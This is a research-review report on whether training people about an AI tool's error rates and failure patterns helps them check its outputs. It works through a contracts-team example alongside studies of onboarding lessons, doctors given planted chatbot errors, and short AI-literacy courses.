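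The percentages probably overstate how easily a normal office tool misleads people. The chatbot was trying to persuade the students, whereas a summary tool that gets a date wrong doesn't argue for it. Nothing was at stake for the students. The rules also forbade outside sources, so Jones and colleagues measured reliance, not verification. But in the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students and one-line hints only 17%. The Berlin aid gave short diagnoses without arguing for them, so this difference is a reason to be careful in applying the Berlin results to language models.

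Using the tool does not by itself give the contracts team practice at judging its summaries. A member who forwards summaries without opening the agreements, like the students without feedback, doesn't find out whether she was right to accept them. In a training session, she can decide whether to accept a summary and then see at once whether she was right. The employer needs a set of summaries that somebody has already compared with the agreements, which it will have if it has measured the tool's error rate on its own agreements.

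### How many outputs does it take to meet an error?

The better the tool, the harder it is to practise on its errors. If each output has a chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a trainee sees no errors in *n* outputs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool's error rate is 2%, the chance that a set of 50 practice outputs has no errors in it is 0.98^50, so about 36% of trainees would finish the session without seeing an error. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a trainee needs about 150 outputs (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98).

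| Error rate | Chance of meeting no error in 50 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |

At five minutes each, 149 summaries take more than twelve hours. A member of the contracts team handles about five a day, so that many would take her thirty working days. She would learn from them only if she checked every one and caught every error.

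These figures assume that meeting an error of any kind is enough, which the Berlin experiments give reason to doubt. Suppose that half of the tool's errors are wrong statements and half are omissions, so that each kind occurs in 1% of summaries. A staff member would then have only about a 61% chance of meeting both kinds in 150 summaries, and would need about 370 for a 95% chance.

Trainees would come away from the same practice session with different impressions of the tool. If each trainee checks a different random sample of 50 outputs and the error rate is 2%, about 36% of them would see no errors, 37% would see one, and 26% would see two or more, which is an observed error rate of at least 4%.

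Trainers can add errors on purpose. With ten seeded errors among 50 summaries, everyone meets several, and the trainer can include each kind. Bahner and colleagues did something similar when they had the aid miss two of ten faults in training. Trainers can also seed errors into live work, which spreads the practice over months. But a trainee who sees ten errors in 50 summaries may conclude that the tool is wrong 20% of the time.

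That belief would waste a lot of time in the earlier example where a missed error wastes an hour, because someone who believes the rate is 20% will check everything. At a true rate of 2%, each check takes five minutes and saves slightly less than one, so a team that checked all forty of its daily summaries would lose about two hours and forty minutes a day. Overestimating the rate is much less serious when a missed error wastes ten hours, because every summary is then worth checking even at 2%.

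A trainer can tell trainees that the session contains extra errors and give them the tool's true error rate, but it is uncertain whether they would keep the two rates apart. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, what people saw in the first twenty cases affected how far they followed the model, whatever accuracy figure they had read. But those people had no reason to think the cases had been chosen to be unusually difficult, whereas trainees who know that errors were added deliberately may discount them. The Berlin experiments don't answer the question, because no participant was told a true rate to compare with the failures they had seen.

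A team can also keep the error rate realistic by pooling its practice. If the eight members each work through fifty different, unaltered summaries, they cover 400 and can expect about eight errors. The chance of finding none is less than one in 3,000. They could then go through the errors together, so everyone would see what the errors look like and how rare they are. However, about three of the eight would have no errors in their own summaries, and hearing about a colleague's mistake may have no more effect than a warning.

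## Can people be taught where a system fails as well as how often?

People can learn where a system tends to fail, but in experiments this has only sometimes led them to better decisions. Staff who practise on a random sample of outputs learn the failure patterns slowly, because errors are rare. Teaching should be quicker if somebody first collects the errors and works out what they have in common. Several research groups have tried this, mostly with online workers tested straight after the lessons. They recorded what people believed about a system or how often people used its answers, but not whether people looked for independent evidence, so the results are only indirectly relevant to how staff check a tool's work.

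### From a pile of errors to a lesson

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe the method as a series of stages. The contracts team could follow them like this:

1. Collect a sample of summaries and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Look for groups of agreements on which the tool is wrong unusually often.
3. Describe each group in words that staff can apply to an agreement they haven't seen before.
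4. Turn each description into a guideline, such as "if the agreement has amendments, check the summary", and let staff practise it with feedback.
5. Test whether staff can now tell where the tool is likely to be wrong.

A description of where the tool fails has to use something staff can see before they know whether the output is right. "Summaries that leave out a clause" may fit half of the tool's errors, but nobody can recognise such a summary without reading the agreement. Staff can use "agreements with amendments" because they can easily tell from the file whether an agreement has any.

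Not every group deserves a lesson. Stringham and colleagues judge a group by two measures:

coverage = wrong outputs in the group ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group ÷ right outputs in the group

Coverage is the share of all errors that a lesson about the group could prevent. The error ratio shows how well the description separates wrong outputs from right ones. A group with an error ratio of r has an error rate of r ÷ (1 + r), so a ratio of 0.5 means the tool is wrong one time in three.

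Suppose the contracts team scores 400 summaries, finds 20 wrong, and looks at three overlapping groups of summaries. The last column applies the checking rule with the earlier figures of a 5-minute check, an 80% catch rate and an hour lost per missed error.

| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Error rate | Net minutes saved by checking them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with amendments | 10 | 30 | 50% | 0.33 | 25% | 280 |
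| Agreements scanned sideways | 3 | 1 | 15% | 3 | 75% | 124 |
| Agreements over twenty pages | 16 | 224 | 80% | 0.07 | 6.7% | −432 |

Four-fifths of the errors are in summaries of long agreements, but so are most of the good summaries, and staff who checked every long agreement would lose more than seven hours. Sideways scans are nearly always worth checking, but there are so few that teaching staff about them saves less time than teaching them about amendments.

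Stringham and colleagues treated a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. The amended agreements would fall below that threshold, even though checking them saves the most time. The researchers acknowledge that the right threshold depends on the application and suggest setting it with the people affected. The contracts team can calculate its own threshold from its break-even error rate of 10.4%, which is an error ratio of about 0.12.

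The team should also be wary of groups as small as the four sideways scans, because anyone who looks through dozens of groups will find a few that look bad by chance. Before teaching a pattern, the team should check whether it also appears in a fresh batch of summaries.

### Letting people work out the pattern

One way to teach people a pattern is to show them well-chosen examples and let them infer it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, assumed that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones, and wrote an algorithm that picks the examples that would help such a learner most. It worked well on simulated learners, and in one test four examples raised accuracy at labelling pictures from 91.0% to 96.3%.

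They then tried the method on online workers, who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, a worker could answer or let an AI answer instead. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some of eleven topics and always wrong on the others. The researchers had first examined a real model, but its errors formed only a few small groups.

Fifty workers took a nine-question course. After each question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples and a list of typical words from similar questions, then wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. They could reread their rules during the test. The test had fifteen questions, eight of them on topics where the AI was wrong. Another fifty workers took the test without the course.

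The taught group averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6 on a 100-point scale of how closely their answers matched the correct ones. But the untaught workers had the advantage of being able to see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which the taught workers could not do. The similar scores therefore don't prove that the course was useless.

Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote the right rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. A third group of 50 studied examples chosen by an older method, without the contrasting examples. In that group, 14 wrote the right rules.

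The workers who wrote the right rules after the main course averaged 62.8 in the test, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons help people who understand them. But careful people may simply write better rules and also give better answers, and the detailed scores fit that explanation somewhat better. On the questions they handed to the AI, the workers with the right rules scored 53. They would have scored about 47 by handing over questions at random, and 100 by following their rules perfectly. Most of their advantage came from the questions they answered themselves, on which they scored 74, compared with 61 for the workers with wrong rules.

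### Describing the pattern for them

Half of the workers had missed the pattern, so the next version of the course stated it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces an algorithm that places cases with similar content close together, then looks for neighbourhoods where people use the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each neighbourhood after reading examples from inside and outside it.

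The algorithm then tests the description by looking for cases outside the neighbourhood that fit it and cases inside that don't. The language model uses these cases to revise the description. For a set of photographs of empty highways at night, the first description mentioned the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. After the algorithm found a similar-looking photograph of a busy city street, the model added that the road was uncongested.

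The course, which the researchers call onboarding, gave one lesson for each neighbourhood. In each lesson, people did an example with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the neighbourhood's description, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, and figures for how well people and the AI did on such cases. They could also browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons whose examples they had got wrong.

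Online workers took the course for one of two tasks. In one, they looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. Each experimental group for this task had 50 people, and each test had 20 photographs. In the other, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with help from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some people also saw live recommendations during the test on whether to use the AI's answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

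| Who answered | Photographs | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons, with live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with the AI, live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by a statistically significant 5.4 points but had no detectable effect on the exam questions. After the lessons, people also spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph instead of 7.8, and used the AI's answer more often.

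Even people who had no lessons read a card with general information about the AI, including its average accuracy. The experiment therefore tested what lessons add to a stated accuracy figure, which is close to what an employer would want to know. For the photographs, the card also gave accuracy rates for particular kinds of picture, but not all of them were easy to use. For example, it put the AI's accuracy at 62% when a picture contained one to four traffic lights and 86% when it contained none, but a person who knew which rate applied would already have the answer.

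It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group took a shorter course, with practice and feedback on examples chosen by a different method but no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. That wasn't significantly better than people without lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between the two courses could easily be due to chance too. Some of the descriptions were also too vague to help much. One of the ten read "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most photographs taken from a car. People may have learned more from the examples and feedback than from the descriptions.

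In this study, live recommendations without lessons produced no significant gain on the photographs, even though they spared people from having to remember anything. On the exam questions, people who had only the recommendations did about 5 points worse than people who saw only the AI's answer, though that difference could be due to chance. They also took 6 seconds longer per question.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) were more optimistic. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, they reported that showing people descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of case could make their decisions more accurate. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that both the AI and the descriptions were made up for the experiment. Such results show what people can do with an accurate description of a clear weakness, which may not be available for a real tool.

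### Why the lessons didn't help with a language model

The failure on the exam questions matters most to the contracts team, because that was the task that used a language model. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the failure to the large gap between the AI's accuracy and people's own, and to the explanations GPT-3.5 gave with its answers. Some explanations contained signs of doubt, such as a statement that the question did not specify which president it was about, so even people who had no lesson could see that the answer might be wrong.

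Stringham and colleagues looked for other causes, including the possibility that the model's errors had no pattern to teach. To test this, they sorted questions by labels that people had already given them and applied their threshold of 0.5. In the health section of MMLU, two subjects passed and together contained 36.7% of GPT-3.5's errors. In the mathematics section, all five subjects passed. The errors therefore had teachable patterns, although a lesson covering all of mathematics can't help anyone decide which mathematics questions to doubt.

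A more likely cause was that the automatic methods described the patterns badly. Stringham and colleagues gave several methods the model's errors and had another AI model rate how well the resulting descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. For errors in abstract algebra, one description rated 3 referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", while one rated 4 listed field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups.

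The simplest method was to give a language model all the errors at once and ask what they had in common. It often did better, with averages from about 2.9 to 4.5 when it worked from the questions alone, and an employer could try it cheaply. But the ratings measure only how well a method recovered the known patterns, not how many false ones it also produced. A description of a weakness that doesn't exist would send staff to check the wrong documents, so someone who knows the work should compare each description with the errors before anyone teaches it.

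Stringham and colleagues also argue that the 2023 study measured the wrong thing. Someone may learn that GPT-3.5 is bad at a subject and still get a question wrong because she doesn't know the answer either, so the lesson would have no effect on her accuracy. They propose asking people only whether they would use the AI for a given question.

Their own study had 20 participants, all doctoral students in language technology or their friends. Each looked at 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons based on the descriptions from the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved. The effect was large for a study of this kind (a Cohen's d of 0.88) and very unlikely to be due to chance.

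That evidence is weaker than it looks, because there was no untaught group and some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice. The researchers also seem to have marked answers by the guideline for each kind of question, not by whether GPT-3.5 got that particular question right. If so, the test measured whether people could apply what they had just learned, which is necessary for predicting errors but not the same as predicting them.

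Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and the correct answer to these was "uncertain". Nobody could have known that beforehand. The score on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, which alone would raise a person's total by about 16 percentage points. The average gain was 11 points among people with graduate training in computer science and 20 points among the rest, so most of the improvement may come from people learning when to answer "uncertain".

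The results for individual subjects are more informative. The table shows some of the largest changes in the share of correct responses.

| Subject of the question | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

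People improved on nearly all the subjects that the lessons named, but got worse on some similar ones. The lessons taught that GPT-3.5 was good at sociology, and people seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They expected it to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons, and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about mathematics to statistics and machine learning.

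The contracts team could make the same mistake. Staff who learn that the tool does well on leases may stop checking equipment leases, which nobody has tested it on. A trainer can guard against this by including near misses in the practice and giving feedback on whether the guideline applies to each one.

It also remains unproven that the 2023 study's accuracy measure hid what people had learned. Stringham and colleagues didn't measure accuracy themselves, and they used a different kind of participant. When they tried their test on six online workers, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices or misunderstood the task. Rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem, so they recruited students and friends instead. The workers in the 2023 study came from the same recruitment website as those six, so perhaps some of them never absorbed the lessons.

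### Fewer patterns in a better model

The number of patterns worth teaching depends on the model. Stringham and colleagues applied their threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems, which the problems' creators had sorted into 49 skills. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of 0.5 or more on five skills, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. OpenAI's later and better GPT-4o met the threshold on only one skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet met it on seven.

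These counts leave out another skill, on which accuracy was 0%. Its error ratio is infinite because there are no right answers to divide by, and including it would have skewed the analysis. An employer would still want to teach staff about this failure before any other.

Someone who learned GPT-4o's one failure pattern perfectly, and avoided the model for all those problems, would still encounter nearly nine-tenths of its errors without warning, though one pattern is easier to remember than five. If better models generally make fewer errors and spread them more thinly, lessons about failure patterns will become shorter but less useful. The real model that Mozannar and colleagues examined in 2021 already had this problem, so they replaced it with a simulation.

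Lowering the threshold would bring back some patterns, and Stringham and colleagues suggest that this may be necessary for very accurate models. In the contracts team's example, if a missed error wastes ten hours, a kind of agreement with an error ratio of only 0.04, or 4%, is well worth checking, but it is difficult to find. To collect 20 errors from a tool with a 1% error rate, the team would have to score about 2,000 summaries, which would take some 167 hours at five minutes each. Fewer errors would probably not show a pattern. The automatic search is no easier for a model with fewer patterns, since Stringham and colleagues found no link between the number of patterns and how well the methods described them.

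All of these models are out of date, and the trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o comes from comparing two models on one set of school problems. Employers also give better tools harder work, where new failure patterns may appear. But these models differ enough that the team would need a new list of failure patterns, as well as a new error rate, whenever the vendor replaced the model.

### What if the user can't do the task?

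Knowing where a tool fails may not help someone who can't do the work without it. On the exam questions, people working alone got 52.8% right. Suppose GPT-3.5 is right two times in three on some subject, an error ratio of 0.5, which is just enough to count as a failure pattern. A person who followed a guideline not to use it on that subject, and who was no better at that subject than at the others, would lower her accuracy there from 67% to 53%.

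If she has to choose between the tool's answer and her own, she should avoid the tool on a group of cases only if she does better there herself. Writing *a* for her accuracy on the group, this means that the error ratio has to be above

(1 − a) ÷ a

That is about 0.89 for someone who is right 53% of the time and 0.11 for someone who is right 90% of the time. The same list of failure patterns may therefore help an expert and harm a beginner. The algorithm in the 2023 study accounted for this by comparing the AI's performance with people's, while the threshold that Stringham and colleagues used was based only on the AI's errors. They acknowledge that guiding users who can't complete the task themselves is an open problem.

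One response is to teach people the task itself. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used the hotel-review task from Lai and Tan's earlier experiment and taught people the signs a model uses to recognise fake reviews. For example, people who invent a stay tend to mention the city by name instead of describing the room. In their first experiment, 480 online workers, split equally between five kinds of tutorial and no tutorial, each judged 20 reviews without help.

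After a tutorial, people got around 60% right, compared with 86% for the model. Every version of the tutorial did better than no tutorial, but the difference was significant for only two, a list of guidelines and a set of ten random examples. Another version combined guidelines with specially selected examples, and 90% of the people who took it called it useful, although its improvement was not significant. In a second experiment, people who took this combined tutorial and also saw the telling words highlighted in each review got about 70% right, which was still less than they would have got by copying the model every time.

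These tutorials could not have taught anyone where the model fails, because all ten examples were ones the model had classified correctly. In a small trial with 16 graduate students, Lai and colleagues also found that 7 of the 12 who saw examples only memorised words or matched patterns, and that some couldn't see why a word counted as a sign of a fake. Students who got guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to keep them in view. A contracts officer might likewise do better with a short list of failure patterns beside the tool than with a longer course.

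The objection is much weaker when people can look something up or ask for help. In the exam experiment, people could only use the AI's answer or guess. A contracts officer who couldn't write a good summary of an amended agreement in an hour may still be able to check one date against the amendment in a minute.

An officer who can't check the tool's work herself can pass it to someone who can. Suppose the tool gets 25% of tax clauses wrong, a missed error wastes an hour, and an officer who knows little about tax would catch one error in ten. Her five-minute check would save 1.5 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing. A tax specialist who catches nine in ten would save 13.5 minutes, so asking one is worthwhile whenever the answer takes less time than that. The guideline for that officer should be "send tax clauses to the specialist" rather than "be careful with tax clauses".

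## Do professionals who have had AI training still accept wrong answers?

Professionals who have had AI training still accept wrong answers. In a trial in Pakistan, doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course gave worse diagnoses when researchers planted errors in a chatbot's advice. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done even worse. Some studies compare trained and untrained people, but their results conflict, and the most detailed of them tested school pupils. The courses also covered AI in general. Their descriptions mention limitations, prompt writing and evaluating answers, but not how often a particular tool makes errors on a particular kind of work.

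### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could use their usual reference sources and could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each patient. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

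In *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a preregistered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. The marking scheme gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps, so a participating doctor who adopted a wrong diagnosis could still earn some points.

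| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagnostic answer | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis only | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups had unaltered advice. If the planted errors did not lower scores on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where it would have been about 28 points for the whole answer. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary for practising doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap among those who did consult it was nearer 40 points. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that reading a wrong recommendation lowered a doctor's score substantially.

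The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a second registration of the trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), required at least ten hours of instruction, with hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content. Doctors in an earlier trial by the same group took 20 hours of training, which, according to LUMS, included how to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. If the later course was similar, these doctors had studied how to recognise AI errors before being misled by them.

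The doctors probably had the medical knowledge to catch the errors. The researchers meant the errors to be subtle but clinically significant, and ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. Time pressure doesn't seem to fully explain the results either, because the doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and those in the earlier trial needed about ten.

We don't know how much the course helped, because we don't know how many points untrained doctors would have lost to the same errors. If they would have lost 25 points, the course prevented nearly half of the damage. If they would have lost 14, it made no difference, and if they would have lost only 8, it made doctors more vulnerable, perhaps by making them more comfortable with the tool. The result fits all three possibilities equally well, but it does show that 20 hours of general training is not enough to protect professionals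 from a chatbot's errors. Another trial may narrow the range. Tundra Space's *Effect of Large Language Model Assistance on Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* describes a study of 240 doctors, planned for July to September 2026, that will compare access to a language model and brief training in its use with conventional searching.

The main outcomes in the Lahore trial also measured doctors' answers, not whether they checked the AI's work. Some doctors may have accepted a wrong recommendation without looking anything up, while others may have looked up the right facts but failed to notice that these contradicted the recommendation, as some students did in the Berlin spacecraft experiments. An employer would need a different remedy for each problem.

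The group's earlier trial gives no reason to think that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among 58 trained doctors, those who could use GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The doctors in the later trial scored 73.3% with advice that was wrong half the time. The comparison is loose, because the cases may have differed.

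The earlier trial also suggests the opposite problem, that its trained doctors ignored or misused sound advice. GPT-4o working alone beat the doctors who were using it by 11.5 points. The doctors did outperform it in 31% of cases, though, and Qazi said that those cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. If the model misses the same kinds of things in new cases, a course could teach this failure pattern.

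*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with less experienced people, a class of 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

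So when consulting the chatbot changed a student's accuracy, the change was for the worse about 29% of the time. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged group did. They knew the AI had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. The students with the lowest initial scores gained most, which is partly to be expected from chance, since someone who happens to do badly on a first attempt tends to do better on a second. As in Lahore, everyone had received the teaching, so one can't tell what the lecture contributed. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining such teaching with practice on cases and a staff-led discussion afterwards.

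### A benchmark score and a traffic light

The Lahore group next tried giving trained doctors some help at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. This time three of the six recommendations were wrong for everybody. One group saw the recommendations alone, while the other also saw two cues:

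- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which was the same for every case.
- A rating of the recommendation for the case in hand, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light.

The rating came from three language models, which each stated their confidence in the recommendation. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. With a hypothetical benchmark accuracy of 90%, an average confidence of 85% would give a red light and 95% an orange one.

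Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues therefore probably helped, but the data are compatible with anything from a trivial benefit to a very large one. This gain can't be reliably compared with the 14-point drop that errors caused in the first trial, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free advice.

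The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything, which is the question of interest for calibration training. Doctors in the treated group all saw both the figure and the colours, while those in the other group saw neither. The figure may account for all of the effect or none of it, or it may have helped only by making sense of the colours. The colours also carried some of the benchmark information, because the benchmark set the boundary between red and orange. Separating the effects would take four groups: one shown only the figure, one shown only the colours, one shown both and one shown neither.

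The case ratings look like the better candidate, because a red light flags a particular recommendation, while stating an accuracy figure on its own has mostly had small effects. But case-by-case advice doesn't always work. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, live recommendations about when to use an AI produced no significant gain by themselves.

Errors may also have been easier to detect in this trial than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted them and most were not mistakes that the models would have made themselves. One of the three models in the registered plan was GPT-5.1, which was therefore rating altered versions of its own kind of advice. When GPT-5.1 makes a real mistake, it may well be confident in it, and the other two models may make the same mistake. The light would then be orange or green when the doctor needed a red warning.

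The 7.6-point gain is also an average over good and bad recommendations. Doctors could have improved by rejecting more of the bad ones, accepting more of the good ones, or both. An employer considering copying the scheme would need to know which, because a cue that mainly reassures people about good advice does little to stop them accepting bad advice.

### Comparing trained people with untrained ones

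Surveys suggest that people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite work by Jacobs and colleagues on clinicians choosing treatments. Clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were "extremely familiar". But agreeing with an AI isn't an error in itself, and clinicians who have taught themselves about machine learning probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, so a course might not make other people as cautious.

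By contrast, in a 2023 experiment, Boston Consulting Group consultants used a language model for business tasks, and those who had first received short training in using it reportedly did worse on a task beyond the model's ability. Such training could plausibly have that effect by making people more confident in the tool or in their own skill with it. But the training was more like a prompt-writing course than calibration training, so the result is a warning about courses in how to use a tool, not evidence against teaching error rates.

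Puppart and Aru ran an experiment with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also read how it works, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. This took them about three and a half minutes longer. All the pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong.

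| Measure | Short introduction only | With the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Mistakes of either kind, out of eight | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance, but the rise in right answers rejected was statistically significant. The last three rows follow from the first two, and resemble the results of the more suspicious user in the contracts example. The fall in d′ could be due to chance in a group this small. But there is no sign that the text made pupils better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who skimmed it in under 30 seconds, which should have made the text look more effective.

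Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help the pupils much. They rejected 69 in all, but then had only their own reasoning to rely on, and picked the right answer from four options 22 times, or about 32%, when guessing would have given 25%. Puppart and Aru evidently expected better, since they had chosen puzzles meant for younger pupils.

According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that another short text, which took five minutes, reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The Estonian experiment gave 36 pupils eight puzzles each, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is stronger evidence that a general text can cause needless rejections than that it can't prevent errors.

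A longer course that included practice had clearer effects on behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Small groups of students then practised on tasks unlike those in the later test. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked again.

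Two days later, 116 students worked on six science problems with a chatbot; 76 of them had attended and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. Nobody told the students this. Students who had attended accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% among the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% among the others.

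Students who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers better, at least by the measure used. Both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt had been a good one, but the difference was larger among those who had attended. Their final work averaged 11.4 out of 20, only slightly better than the other group's 10.3. They were not significantly better at telling good prompts from vague ones (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28). Clerc and colleagues think the workshop may have done more to teach students to act on their doubts than to notice them.

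Asking a follow-up question doesn't verify an answer, because the question goes back to the same chatbot. Clerc and colleagues say that checking facts against external sources was outside the scope of both the workshop and the measures. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one, because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and the classes may have differed in scientific ability, which nobody measured. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test.

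The Estonian text and the French workshop differed in method as well as length. The pupils in Estonia read about errors, while the students in France tried things out and saw the results. The Berlin experiments suggest that the workshop should work better, but the two results can't be compared directly because one study measured whether people accepted a wrong answer and the other whether they failed to ask a follow-up question.

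### From general courses to error rates

A general course on AI's weaknesses gives people a reason to be more suspicious, but it doesn't tell them how suspicious to be. Suppose a contracts team uses a summary tool that is wrong 5% of the time. One member thinks it is never wrong, and her colleague thinks it is wrong 20% of the time. After a course full of examples of invented facts, she might guess 10% and he might guess 40%. She would now overestimate the error rate, and his estimate would be further off than before. Only a figure for this tool could have lowered his estimate.

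For this reason, the needless rejections in Estonia are weak evidence against teaching error rates. People who are told that a tool has an error rate of 5% also learn that 95% of its outputs are right. Puppart and Aru recommend that future courses present a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses, and describe the kinds of task on which it is reliable. That comes close to teaching conditional error rates, though their own text didn't do it.

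In this group of studies, the closest thing to such a lesson is a warning that Chiang and Yin tested in 2021. According to Puppart and Aru, people read a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before, and this significantly reduced over-reliance. Because the warning named a kind of case, people could in principle apply it to some outputs and not others. In 2022, Chiang and Yin studied broader machine learning lessons for laypeople, which are closer to the general courses that employers buy.

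The Lahore results are harder to generalize because the doctors faced so many errors. Suppose ChatGPT were right on 90% of cases like these and a course had taught the doctors so. A doctor who believed it would reasonably expect at most one bad recommendation in six. The chance of that is about 89%, while the chance of three or more is under 2%. She would have had good reason to trust most of what she read, and would have accepted the planted errors. A colleague wrongly taught that the chatbot fails half the time would have been better prepared. A trial that plants many more errors than the tool really makes can therefore make accurate training look worse than training that exaggerates the error rate.

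## Does knowing the error rate make people check more?

Knowing a tool's error rate seems to affect which outputs people check, but there is little evidence that it makes them check more overall. No study appears to have tested this directly by telling only some staff the rate and using software to record who then looks at independent evidence. In the closest experiments, everyone learned how accurate the AI was, or how confident it was in each answer, and people looked things up less when the figure was favourable.

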